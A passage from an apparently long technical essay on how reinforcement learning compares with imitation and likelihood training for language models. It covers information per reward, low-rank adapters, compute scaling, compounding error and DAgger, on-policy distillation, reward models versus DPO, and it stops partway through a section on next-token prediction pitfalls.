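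*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) shows that a few bits of information can make a large difference. It proves that, under certain assumptions, picking one of eight trained models introduces at most three bits of information about which answers are correct. If one model scored 90% and the other seven scored 10%, using those three bits to pick the best model instead of another would raise the score by 80 percentage points.

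*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* replies to Ord mainly by arguing that RL's few bits all concern success at the task, whereas most of the bits in pretraining concern something else and act as noise. RL can therefore greatly improve a strong model, sometimes within ten training steps, but it can't provide the enormous number of bits needed to learn a language from scratch. The essay describes itself as speculative and reports no experiments of its own.

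It also claims that RL beats repeated SFT on a model's own successes because SFT has to fit every incidental token. That explanation is incomplete, because both methods train on the incidental tokens and their updates on fresh successes can be identical. If a choice of words doesn't affect success, it is equally common in successes and in attempts generally, so its effect on the updates averages out over many fresh attempts. Incidental tokens are a bigger problem when SFT makes repeated passes over a fixed set of solutions, since the model can then memorise their wording.

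### Getting more than one bit from an attempt

A developer can give partial credit by rewarding an agent for the number of tests its program passes. With ten tests, this reward has 11 possible values and provides up to 3.5 bits. Ord notes that a 32-bit reward could in theory carry 32 bits, but he doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits.

Value estimates help the trainer assign credit to steps within an attempt. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) treats $-\log_2 p(s)$ as the number of bits still needed for success, where $p(s)$ is the chance of succeeding from situation $s$. A solution that starts with a 1-in-8 chance needs 3 bits, and a step that raises the chance to 1 in 2 supplies 2 of them. But these estimates are learned from earlier rewards, so with a pass-or-fail score they mainly help the trainer make better use of information the agent has already collected.

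Text can provide much more new information. A failed program often returns an error message, such as "division by zero" with a line number, which ordinary outcome-based RL reduces to a score of 0. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, use the message to correct individual tokens. The model first writes an attempt $y$ at a problem $x$ and receives feedback $f$. The same model then rereads the attempt with the feedback in view, and the trainer calculates how much this changes the probability of each token:

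$$A_t = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

If the feedback lowers a token's probability from 0.4 to 0.1, its advantage is −1.39, and training makes the token less likely. Tokens that the feedback doesn't affect have an advantage near zero.

Hübotter and colleagues compared training with textual feedback to Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method that scores each attempt against the average of its group. On LiveCodeBench programming problems, Qwen3-8B reached 48.8% with textual feedback and 41.2% with GRPO, and training with textual feedback matched GRPO's final score after a quarter as many attempts. The model can also learn from textual feedback before its first success. On problems that the model had less than a 3% chance of solving in 64 attempts, this training found solutions with a third as many attempts as repeated sampling.

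The model has to understand the feedback, though. *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation* (2026) points out that this method doesn't train the model to interpret feedback better. Hübotter and colleagues found larger gains in larger models.

On-policy distillation also gives a signal at every token, but needs a stronger teacher. McKay reports in *Thinking Machines Claims 30x Cost Cut for Training AI Models* that a model trained this way reached 70% on AIME 2024 in 1,800 GPU-hours, compared with 17,920 for RL. This reduction in compute applies to passing on a skill that the teacher already has. Xu, Sang and colleagues (2026) therefore recommend in *Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation* using outcome rewards for models strong enough to discover better behaviour, and token-by-token teaching to pass that behaviour on to smaller models.

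### How few parameters does RL need?

If RL provides so few bits, a small change to the network should be able to store them. Schulman and colleagues tested this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a weight matrix $W$ and trains two much smaller matrices $A$ and $B$:

$$W' = W + \gamma BA$$

Here $\gamma$ is a constant, and a number called the rank sets the size of $A$ and $B$. In RL on mathematics problems, an adapter of rank 1, the smallest possible, performed as well as training all the parameters of Llama-3.1-8B. In one experiment, the model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 problems, which gives at most 320,000 bits of information, while the rank-1 adapter had 3 million parameters. In SFT on larger datasets, the low-rank adapters fell behind when they ran out of capacity. Thinking Machines Lab predicts that LoRA could also reproduce R1-Zero's training, but did not test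 this.

In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) shrank the adapter much further. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, by adjusting a few numbers and using fixed random matrices to spread them across the network.

| Trained parameters | Score after RL | Score after SFT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
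| 120 | 95% | 84% |

Thirteen parameters take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits. Morris and colleagues argue that the reward separates useful features from irrelevant ones, while SFT has to store both. Their explanation fits the capacity argument, although it concerns the size of the update rather than the capacity of the whole network. The SFT solutions also came from another source, so the two methods differed in data as well as objective.

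Such a small update almost certainly didn't teach the model mathematics from scratch. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and that RL changed its style, for example by making answers longer. In another of their comparisons, which used a different test set-up, the same model scored 88.2% on GSM8K before RL, so part of the 15-point gain may reflect how the test prompted the model. On harder tests, training 13 parameters gave about two-thirds of the improvement from full training. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance, and all the tests were in mathematics.

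### What does more RL compute buy?

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study how performance grows with RL compute. They fitted the success rate $R_C$ after an amount of compute $C$ to an S-shaped curve:

$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\mathrm{mid}}/C)^B}$$

$R_0$ is the starting success rate, $A$ is the ceiling, $C_{\mathrm{mid}}$ is the compute that achieves half of the possible gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises. With $B = 2$, close to a reported value, doubling the compute from $C_{\mathrm{mid}}$ raises the share of the possible gain from 50% to 80%. Doubling it again raises the share only to 94%.

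ScaleRL, a recipe that combines the best design choices, was tested in a 100,000 GPU-hour run on a model with 8 billion parameters. A curve fitted to the first half of the run closely predicted the second half. Two of the choices that raised the performance ceiling follow from the information limit. One is to ignore problems on which every attempt got the same score, and the other is to permanently drop problems once the model solves them in at least 90% of its attempts.

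The ceiling also depends on the model and the length of its attempts. A larger model outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the RL compute. Raising the maximum length from about 14,000 to 32,000 tokens slowed early progress but improved final performance, so long attempts can be worth the compute even though they provide the fewest bits per token. These results come mostly from mathematics problems similar to those in training, with some programming, and they don't show whether RL on long agent tasks is equally predictable.

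In the later paper *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimated from OpenAI's published results that RL training typically needs 10,000 times as much compute to match the gain from using 100 times as much compute when a model answers. Low information per token can't explain this by itself, because a constant handicap would increase the compute needed for every improvement without making the returns diminish faster. Attempts that grow longer during training could make them diminish faster. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that there is little data on RL scaling and that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly.

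Khatri and colleagues report that RL compute grew more than tenfold between OpenAI's o1 and o3, with a similar jump between xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4. Ord argues that developers could make such large increases only because they started from very little RL. If a developer started at R1-Zero's 3.75% of pretraining compute and increased RL tenfold without changing pretraining, RL would take up about 27% of the combined total. After another tenfold increase, RL would use nearly four times as much compute as pretraining. These figures are illustrative, not estimates for any of the models above.

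## What happens when an imitator leaves the states its demonstrations covered?

Demonstrations show an agent what to do at every step, but only in situations that the demonstrator reached. A good driver stays near the middle of the road, so recordings of good driving contain few examples of steering back from the edge. A network trained on these recordings will sometimes steer slightly wrong and drift to a part of the road it rarely saw in training. It is more likely to steer badly there, which takes it even further from the middle. Researchers call this compounding error. It results from covariate shift, the difference between the situations in the training data and those the agent meets in use.

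RL, by contrast, trains an agent on the situations its own mistakes lead to. The size of this advantage depends on how much damage compounding errors do and whether an imitator can get the same practice without a reward.

### Why the cost can grow with the square of the task's length

Stephane Ross, who trained the SuperTuxKart driver, proved the classic result with Drew Bagnell in 2010. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate it and propose a remedy. Suppose a task has $T$ steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. In the situations the expert reaches, the learner chooses differently from the expert with an average probability of $\epsilon$. The learner's expected total cost $C(\hat\pi)$ then satisfies

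$$C(\hat\pi) \le C(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

where $\pi^*$ is the expert.

The proof is short if the expert always makes the same choice in the same situation. Until its first mistake, the learner is in the situations the expert would have reached. The chance that the first mistake comes at step $t$ is therefore at most $\epsilon_t$, the learner's error rate at that step on the expert's situations. This mistake can spoil at most $T-t+1$ steps, including its own, so

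$$\text{extra cost} \le \sum_{t=1}^{T} \epsilon_t\,(T-t+1) \le T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\epsilon_t = T^2\epsilon$$

One factor of $T$ comes from the number of chances to make a mistake, and the other from the number of steps a mistake can spoil.

The table shows the effect of a 1% error rate per step.

| Steps in the task | Chance of no mistake | Average steps lost if a mistake spoils the rest | Average steps lost if each mistake is repaired at once |
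|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 20 | 82% | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 37% | 37 | 1 |
| 200 | 13% | 114 | 2 |

Lengthening the task from 10 steps to 20 nearly quadruples the loss when mistakes are permanent, but only doubles it when the agent repairs them. With permanent mistakes, the growth slows on long tasks because the agent can't lose more steps than the task has. The bound guarantees nothing at 100 steps, because it allows a loss of 100, the most the agent could lose.

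Real tasks fall between these extremes. Ross and colleagues cite a 2006 example by Matti Kääriäinen in which a learner predicts each item in a sequence from the one before. If the learner errs 1% of the time when it sees the correct previous item, then by his formula it would get about 29 of 100 items wrong when it has to rely on its own predictions.

### Asking the expert about the learner's situations

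The remedy is DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The learner imitates ordinary demonstrations, then attempts the task itself. The expert labels each situation the learner reaches with the action the expert would have taken. The trainer adds these labels to the data, retrains the learner on everything collected so far, and repeats the process. In early rounds the expert can take some of the actions, so a poor learner doesn't spend all its time in situations a better one would avoid.

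The driver now gets examples of steering back from the edge of the road. Ross and colleagues prove that, with enough rounds, DAgger finds a policy whose extra cost is at most about $uT\epsilon$. Here $\epsilon$ is the error rate in the situations the learners themselves reach, and $u$ is the most that a single mistake can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. With 1% error over 100 steps, the bound is about 1 if $u = 1$, and about 5 if the expert needs up to five steps to recover. If a mistake sends the car over a cliff, even the expert can't recover, so $u$ can be as large as $T$ and the bound is again quadratic in $T$.

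Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on SuperTuxKart with a human expert, and on Super Mario Bros. with a planning program as the expert. DAgger outperformed earlier methods on both games. However, it needs the expert to be available during training, which may be impractical or impossible.

### When plain imitation avoids the quadratic cost

The quadratic bound takes the error rate as given, but the error rate depends on how much data the learner has. Foster and colleagues asked how many demonstrations behavioural cloning needs when it uses the log loss, the standard loss for training language models. Their main bound is

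$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

Here $J$ is the expected return, $R$ is the largest possible total reward, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the learner could choose from, $n$ is the number of complete demonstrations, and $\delta$ is the chance that the guarantee fails. The length of the task does not appear in the bound. With a maximum reward of 1, a million possible policies, 10,000 demonstrations and $\delta = 5\%$, the learner's return is at most 0.014 below the expert's, whether the task has 50 steps or 5,000.

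This result assumes that one of the learner's possible policies matches the expert exactly, and that the expert always makes the same choice in the same situation. It also assumes that the total reward stays within a fixed range as the task gets longer, and that the number of possible policies doesn't grow with the task's length. The last assumption is reasonable when the agent uses the same network at every step, as most do, but not when it has to learn a separate rule for each step.

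The proof avoids the quadratic growth by using the chance that the learner and the expert disagree anywhere in a whole attempt. This chance is the same whichever of them is in control, because they are in the same situations until they first disagree. The log loss adds up over a whole demonstration, so minimising it fits the probabilities of whole trajectories and makes this chance small. An attempt with a disagreement can lose at most $R$, however early it occurs.

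Longer demonstrations also contain more data. To complete 90% of attempts without a mistake, a learner needs an error rate of about 0.1% per step on a 100-step task and 0.01% on a 1,000-step task. But each demonstration of the longer task records ten times as many choices, so under these assumptions the same number of demonstrations can be enough.

If the agent can earn up to 1 at every step, $R$ and the bound both grow linearly with the length of the task, as in DAgger's guarantee. Foster and colleagues prove that no method of questioning the expert during training can improve on this for every set of policies, even when mistakes are easy to repair. Imitating an expert who chooses partly at random is harder. If rewards accumulate, the number of demonstrations needed grows in the worst case with the square of the task's length, and questioning the expert doesn't remove that growth.

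DAgger can still be much better on particular problems. Foster and colleagues construct a two-step task in which the expert's first action follows a very complicated pattern, but a simple second action can correct any mistake. A learner with only demonstrations has to learn the complicated pattern, whereas DAgger can learn the correction.

Foster and colleagues also tested their theory with a simulated walking robot and the Atari game BeamRider, on tasks of 50 to 500 steps. The gap between imitator and expert did not grow with task length. Each imitator had the same network design as its expert, so an exact match was possible. In a third task, where a small language model had to close sets of brackets in the right order, the gap did grow. They attribute this to the expert's policy becoming more complex as the sequences became longer.

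Errors do not have to compound in imitation, but they can when the assumption of an exact match fails. This often happens in practice, for example when a small model imitates a much larger one. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) shows that next-token prediction can then multiply the unavoidable mismatch by a factor proportional to the sequence length. Its worst-case results suggest that another efficient algorithm is unlikely to do much better from the same data, although the paper notes that its measure of mismatch may not be meaningful for language-model pretraining.

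### LeCun's argument against token-by-token generation

Yann LeCun makes a similar argument against all language models that write one token at a time. If each token has a probability $e$ of leaving the set of correct answers, the chance that an answer of $n$ tokens is correct is

$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

If each token has an independent 0.1% chance of being wrong, the chance of an output with no errors is 37% for 1,000 tokens and less than 0.01% for 10,000. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reports that LeCun presented this argument alongside his proposed alternative, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture.

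This argument applies equally to language models trained with RL, since they also write one token at a time. It assumes that errors are independent and that the model can't recover from them. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but asks whether these assumptions describe real systems, especially those that check their work. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, recounts that LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. Fridman suggested that training might instead pull a model back towards the truth.

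Even a small chance of recovery can greatly reduce the time a model spends off course. Suppose a model goes wrong with probability $e$ at each step, and returns to a correct line of reasoning with probability $r$ at each step after that. In the long run, it spends a fraction $e/(e+r)$ of its steps off course. With $e = 1\%$ and $r = 50\%$, this is about 2%, however long the answer is.

DeepSeek-R1 generated about 12,000 tokens per AIME problem and solved about 80% of the 2024 problems. If LeCun's assumptions held, it could have made a fatal error only about once in 53,000 tokens. More plausibly, R1 made mistakes more often than that and corrected many of them, since R1-Zero had learned during RL to check its work.

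Models don't always recover, though. Sinha, Arun and colleagues tested this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) with a task that needs no planning. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. In each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but even the best in this test, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error when it answered directly.

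Sinha and colleagues then replaced the models' earlier answers with histories containing a chosen share of errors. The models were less accurate at turn 100 when the history contained more errors. A turn counted as correct if the model added properly to the previous total, even if that total was wrong, so the drop was not just old errors carrying forward. This compounding of errors also occurred in larger models. Sinha and colleagues suspect that training a model to predict likely text teaches it to continue an error-filled record with more errors.

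Models that write one token at a time can carry out long tasks accurately when they reason before answering. Without writing out its reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 failed to carry out even four steps in a single turn, while R1, which wrote out its reasoning, carried out more than 100 and GPT-5 more than 2,100. R1 also had more RL than V3, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from RL.

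### When a model treats its own actions as evidence

A perfect predictor can still fail as an agent if the expert knew something the agent doesn't. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains this with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens it. A model trained on records of the expert's choices learns that each box is chosen half the time and that the chosen box always contains the prize.

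Both facts are true of the expert. But if the model acts by sampling from its predictions, it picks a box at random and then expects the prize with certainty, although the real chance is 50%. It has treated its own choice as if an informed expert had made it. The correct calculation treats the choice as an intervention, which tells the model nothing about where the prize was:

$$P(\text{prize} \mid \text{expert opens box 1}) = 1 \qquad P(\text{prize} \mid do(\text{open box 1})) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

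The "do" marks an action that the agent chose without the expert's knowledge.

A model that mistakes its own actions for the expert's can become more confident in an action even after it fails. Ortega and colleagues simulated a machine with five levers, one of which pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows the best lever and pulls it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose a model that doesn't know the best lever pulls lever 3 and gets nothing. It should lower its probability that lever 3 is best from 20% to about 8%. If it treats the pull as the expert's, it instead raises the probability to 33%, because the expert's apparent choice is stronger evidence than the failed pull. The paper shows three simulated runs for each method. The model that made this mistake settled on a wrong lever in two of its runs, while the model that treated its pulls as interventions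 mostly chose the best lever by the end of all three.

More demonstrations don't solve this problem. The bound by Foster and colleagues doesn't apply, because it assumes the expert's choices depend only on what the learner can also see. Ortega and colleagues propose that the learner act while the expert, who knows the hidden facts, indicates the action they would have taken. This resembles DAgger, which collects the expert's corrections to cover unfamiliar situations, but here the learner needs them even if it can predict the expert perfectly.

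In an imagined example from language, a restaurant's AI tells a customer that cheeseburgers are on the menu, accepts the correction that the menu has tacos instead, and later repeats its original claim. The problem is small if the conversation already reveals what the expert knew, and larger if the model has to guess. RL avoids the error in principle because its training data include what happened after the agent's own uninformed choices.

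### Practice without a task reward

On-policy distillation applies DAgger's main idea to language models. Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues developed an early version in 2023, and Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, by Kevin Lu, made the method widely known in October 2025. The student writes an answer, and a stronger teacher model calculates how likely it would have been to write each token at that point. The advantage of a token $y_t$ is

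$$A_t = \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $y_{<t}$ is what the student has written so far. Training makes a token less likely if the teacher gives it a lower probability than the student did, as in Hübotter and colleagues' method for textual feedback, where the model acts as its own teacher. On average, this reduces the KL divergence from the student to the teacher on the student's own text. Nobody has to check whether the answer is right.

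In one example, a student model treated a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic and did not account for the ice melting. The teacher gave low probabilities to the tokens that began the wrong line of reasoning. It did not penalise the wrong final answer, because that answer followed from the reasoning before it.

Alibaba's Qwen team compared this method with RL, starting both from a model that had already imitated a teacher's answers.

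| Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of the teacher's answers | 55.0% | 55.6% | not reported |
| The same, then RL | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
| The same, then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

McKay's figure of 1,800 GPU-hours for on-policy distillation comes from this experiment, but the 70% score he paired with it comes from a separate run by Thinking Machines. That run raised a model from 60% to 70% using about 77,000 prompts. Thinking Machines estimated that reaching 70% with ordinary SFT would have meant increasing the total from 400,000 prompts to about 2 million. That estimate is an extrapolation, and the SFT answers came from a different teacher, so the comparison is only a rough measure of how much on-policy training helps.

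*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) describes these methods with one formula, which makes it easier to separate practice from reward.

| Method | Who acts while collecting data | Whose actions the learner trains on | Weight of each action |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Teacher | Teacher's | Equal |
| DAgger | Both, with the learner acting more over time | Teacher's | Equal |
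| On-policy distillation | Learner | Learner's | How much more likely the teacher was to choose it |
| RL | Learner | Learner's | How much better than average it turned out |

SFT and DAgger differ only in whether the expert or the learner acts while the data is collected, so comparing them shows how much the learner benefits from training on states it reaches itself. On-policy distillation and RL both train on the learner's own actions. They differ only in whether the weight on each action comes from a teacher or a reward, so comparing them tests which signal works better.

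Li and colleagues tested all four methods on software repair, using a teacher with 30 billion parameters and students with 4 and 8 billion. The DAgger-style students solved 27.3% and 29.8% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues. On-policy distillation came next, 3.9 and 3.6 points behind, followed by SFT and RL. DAgger's lead over SFT is good evidence that practice helps even without a reward, because the DAgger loss ignored test results while the SFT data contained only demonstrations that passed the software's tests. The comparison with RL is weaker, because the RL runs used only 293 tasks and the other methods had access to 2,338.

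On-policy distillation may have lagged because weak students often fail early in a long task, leaving the teacher to advise on attempts that can no longer succeed. In the DAgger version, the teacher takes over some turns, which gets the attempt further. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) uses a simpler method: the student starts, and the expert takes over at a random turn and finishes the task. The student then learns how to continue from a history that includes its own mistakes. The blog post *On Policy Distillation* (2026) discusses research that also found token-by-token distillation brittle on long tasks.

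Without a task reward, the student learns whatever behaviour the teacher has. LMSYS's *OPD Support in Miles* (2026) describes using a teacher that reasoned more briefly to shorten a student's reasoning while preserving its performance. This kind of training may also make the student forget less of its earlier skills than ordinary SFT does, which a later section discusses.

In another experiment, Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics with RL for 70 steps, then used the result as a teacher for a fresh copy of the base model. The copy reached the teacher's AIME score in fewer than 10 steps, with roughly a fiftieth to a hundredth of the compute. The copy needed no reward, but its teacher had needed one to find the better way of solving problems. Once a student matches its teacher on every token, all its advantages are zero and it stops learning, whereas RL can continue as long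 as some attempts score better than others.

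## What can reward training learn that likelihood training on the same data cannot?

When developers train chat models with RL, the reward often comes from a reward model, a network trained to predict which of two responses people prefer. This works better than simpler methods, which is surprising because the reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons it learned from. The policy generates new responses during RL, but these add no information about preferences either, because the reward model scores them instead of a person. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) ask what developers gain by training a reward model and then using RL.

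Maximum likelihood training can fit a policy directly to preference comparisons. The best-known method, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, without training a separate reward model or sampling new responses.

### When both routes lead to the same policy

Both routes usually assume that the chance of people preferring response $\xi_1$ to response $\xi_2$ depends on the difference between their scores:

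$$P(\xi_1 \succ \xi_2) = \sigma\big(r(\xi_1) - r(\xi_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

A policy can serve as its own reward model if the score of a response is the log-probability of writing it, $r_\pi(\xi) = \sum_t \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$. Suppose the available reward models are exactly the scores that the available policies define. Let $\hat r$ be the reward model that makes the recorded comparisons most likely, and let $\hat\pi$ be the policy that makes them most likely when it supplies the scores. Swamy and colleagues prove that

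$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\pi}\big[\hat r(\xi)\big] + H(\pi)$$

where $H(\pi)$ is the entropy of the policy's responses. The right-hand side is RL with a bonus for variety, so RL produces the policy that direct training would have found.

Suppose people prefer response A to response B in 80% of comparisons. The best-fitting reward model scores A higher than B by $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$. RL with the entropy bonus makes each response's probability proportional to $e^{r}$, so the policy writes A four times as often as B. Fitting the policy directly to the comparisons gives the same four-to-one ratio, because $4/(4+1) = 80\%$.

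The theorem assumes perfect optimisation at every stage and no penalty for moving away from a reference model. With such a penalty, RL gives the same result as DPO if the network can represent the ideal solutions exactly. Neither the theorem nor this equivalence depends on the amount of data.

Swamy and colleagues prove a similar result for demonstrations. A method called SPIN treats each demonstration as the preferred response and the model's own attempt as the rejected one. In SPIN's simplest form, the average update is identical to that of SFT, because penalizing all of the model's own attempts equally has no effect on average.

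### Why did the detour help with summaries?

In practice the two routes gave different results. Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia language models of 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise forum posts, using about 93,000 human comparisons. After SFT, they used the same comparisons to train one copy of the model with DPO and another as a reward model. In the "online" version, the policy generated 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and DPO trained the policy to prefer the best to the worst. The other settings were the same as for ordinary, "offline" DPO.

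OpenAI's GPT-4o judged the results. The online version's win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher, and this gap stayed roughly constant with smaller shares of the data. A round of online training also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO, without new human judgements.

They considered several explanations:

| Possible reason for the gap | Why it seems insufficient |
|---|---|
| The policy's own samples are valuable in themselves | The reward model labels them using only what it learned from the original comparisons |
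| Online training keeps the policy closer to the reference model | Both versions used the same penalty |
| Extra samples make the best policy easier to find | Nearly tripling the training data with new prompts barely changed the win rate |
| Reward models make better use of varied data | Online training still helped when all the data came from one policy |
| Reward models generalise better to unfamiliar responses | They were also more accurate on familiar ones, which needs an explanation of its own |

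Any of these could still contribute, but Swamy and colleagues found the least evidence against the explanation based on the generation-verification gap. Good solutions to some tasks are easier to recognise than to produce. For example, to judge a route through a maze, a reward model only has to learn that a good route reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while a policy has to learn which way to turn at every junction.

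Neural networks tend to need fewer examples to learn simple functions. If the rule behind people's preferences is simple, the reward model can learn it from limited data, and RL can then use computation to find the complicated policy that follows from it. Training the policy directly means searching among all possible policies, including many that aren't optimal for any simple rule. DPO treats the policy as a reward model, but it has the same problem because its scores are sums over tokens, and the score of an early token has to reflect everything that could come after it.

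Swamy and colleagues prove that, given a set of simple reward models, RL on the best-fitting one gives the maximum-likelihood policy among those that are optimal for some model in the set. The proof assumes that the network can represent the solutions exactly. RL therefore narrows the search by assuming that the reward is simple, which helps if the assumption is true, but it doesn't create information.

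If this explanation is right, the advantage should disappear on tasks where producing an answer is no harder than judging it. Swamy and colleagues first tested this with summaries of at most two words, using preferences from GPT-4o, and online training added only about 1 point to the win rate. They then tested longer summaries scored with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in order, with a reference written by a person. A reward model that could predict this score would have to encode the reference, and generating the reference would then be just as easy. Online training gave no improvement here, although the policy could still improve, since a second pass of offline DPO gave a small gain.

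Both results fit the explanation, but the two-word result may have another cause. The policy sampled its 25 summaries at a temperature of 0.1, so many of the two-word ones may have been identical, which would leave the reward model little to rank. All of the experiments used one kind of task, fairly small models, and a single batch of ranked samples instead of a full policy-gradient method. Swamy and colleagues expect a larger advantage for agents that have to plan over many steps, but they did not test this.

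### An external checker adds information

The puzzle doesn't arise when the reward comes from running a program's tests or playing out a game. Suppose the recorded data for the three-action task contained only comparisons between A and B. A reward model trained on them would estimate C's value without any data on C, and the policy could not correct that estimate however often it tried C. With an environment that carried out C, repeated trials would soon show that it succeeds 90% of the time.

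RL with an external checker can therefore learn things that likelihood training on the original data can't, because it collects more data. RL with a learned reward model can only make better use of the existing data. The same limit applies if a developer trains a reward model on a checker's past results and then stops using the checker.

### When the useful examples are rare

Sometimes the data contain a good method, but too rarely for a model to use it by default. Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) study this in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, using the parity of a list of bits. Each bit is $+1$ or $-1$, and the answer is their product. Changing any one bit reverses the answer, so a model does no better than one that uses no bits, even if it uses all but one of them.

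The training data mix two kinds of record. A short record gives the bits and then the answer. A long record also gives the running product after each bit, so the model only has to do one small multiplication at a time. Networks learn easily from the long records, but researchers believe that the number of examples needed to learn to give the answer in one step grows exponentially with the number of bits.

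After next-token training, a model imitates the mixture. If 10% of the records are long, it writes out the running products 10% of the time and is right. The other 90% of the time it gives a short answer and is right by chance half the time. A developer can now filter the attempts as described earlier and retrain the model on the correct ones. Of 100 attempts, 10 long and 45 short ones survive, so the long share rises to 10/55, or 18%. In general, a long share of $p$ becomes

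$$p' = \frac{p}{p + \frac{1-p}{2}} = \frac{2p}{1+p}$$

which doubles the odds $p/(1-p)$ in every round.

| Rounds | Long answers | Accuracy when sampling | Accuracy when always taking the likeliest token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 55% | 50% |
| 1 | 18% | 59% | 50% |
| 2 | 31% | 65% | 50% |
| 3 | 47% | 74% | 100% |
| 4 | 64% | 82% | 100% |

The jump in the last column comes when the long share $p$ passes one third. A long answer begins with the first bit, and half of the short guesses happen to begin with the same token. After writing that token, the model continues with probability proportional to $p$ and stops with probability proportional to $(1-p)/2$, so continuing is more likely than stopping once $p > 1/3$. Because the odds double every round, even a starting share of 1 in 1,000 would pass the threshold after nine rounds.

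Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, behaved this way in experiments. Tsilivis and colleagues trained one on almost 13 million sequences, with 50 bits and 25% long records, and it still did no better than guessing when it chose the most likely token each time. RL raised its accuracy to 100% almost immediately, while its answers grew from 1 token to 50. Even a small transformer can represent parity, so the earlier failure was not due to a lack of capacity. With 11 or 12 bits, next-token training alone eventually succeeded.

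Every record already ended with the right answer, so the reward needed no information beyond the data. Likelihood training makes the model reproduce the mixture of short and long records, while RL favours whichever kind is correct more often. A developer who knew that the long records were better could get the same benefit by removing the short ones. When 75% of the records were long, the model quickly learned the task without RL.

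Tsilivis and colleagues also prove that prediction followed by RL learns parity in a number of training steps polynomial in the number of bits, as long as long records aren't exponentially rare. The proof covers a chain of simple linear models, not transformers. It uses repeated training on correct attempts, with a checker that verifies the whole derivation and not only the answer.

Similar behaviour appeared on harder tasks. When 25% of the training examples showed the working, RL raised small transformers' accuracy at multiplying five-digit numbers from close to zero to close to 100%. But with seven-digit numbers and working in only 10% of the examples, the models never learned from the examples that showed the working, and RL failed too. RL can also fail on parity if it starts too early in training.

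The theory fits the pretrained model Llama 3.2 3B less well. Tsilivis and colleagues fine-tuned it on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, with the working removed from 95% of the solutions. With RL, it quickly matched the accuracy of a model fine-tuned on full solutions. It then surpassed that model, writing solutions unlike those in the fine-tuning data, probably by drawing on what it had learned in pretraining. The doubling rule describes at most the first part of this improvement. Real training data also contain faulty reasoning, which the main theory leaves out.

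### When prediction skips the planning step

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, describe a task that next-token training fails to teach, even though every training example is correct and useful. The model receives a map, written as a shuffled list of connections between numbered places, in which several separate paths lead out from a starting point. It also receives the start and the goal, which is the end of one path, and has to write out the route between them.

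Suppose the paths are 7→12→31→4 and 7→50→8→23, and the goal is 23, so the correct answer is 7, 50, 8, 23. In training, the model sees the correct earlier numbers when it predicts each number. It can therefore predict 8 by looking up the connection from 50, and 23 by looking up the connection from 8, without considering the goal. Only the first step requires a choice, because 7 connects to both 12 and 50. The easiest way to choose is to work backwards from 23 to 8 and then to 50.

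Bachmann and Nagarajan call the trick a "Clever Hans" cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's unintended cues. Once the model has learned the trick, the later numbers no longer train it to trace a path backwards. It has to learn the whole procedure from the first step alone, with no credit for getting part of it right. If the procedure combines five operations and the model has ten candidates for each, there are 100,000 combinations to search.

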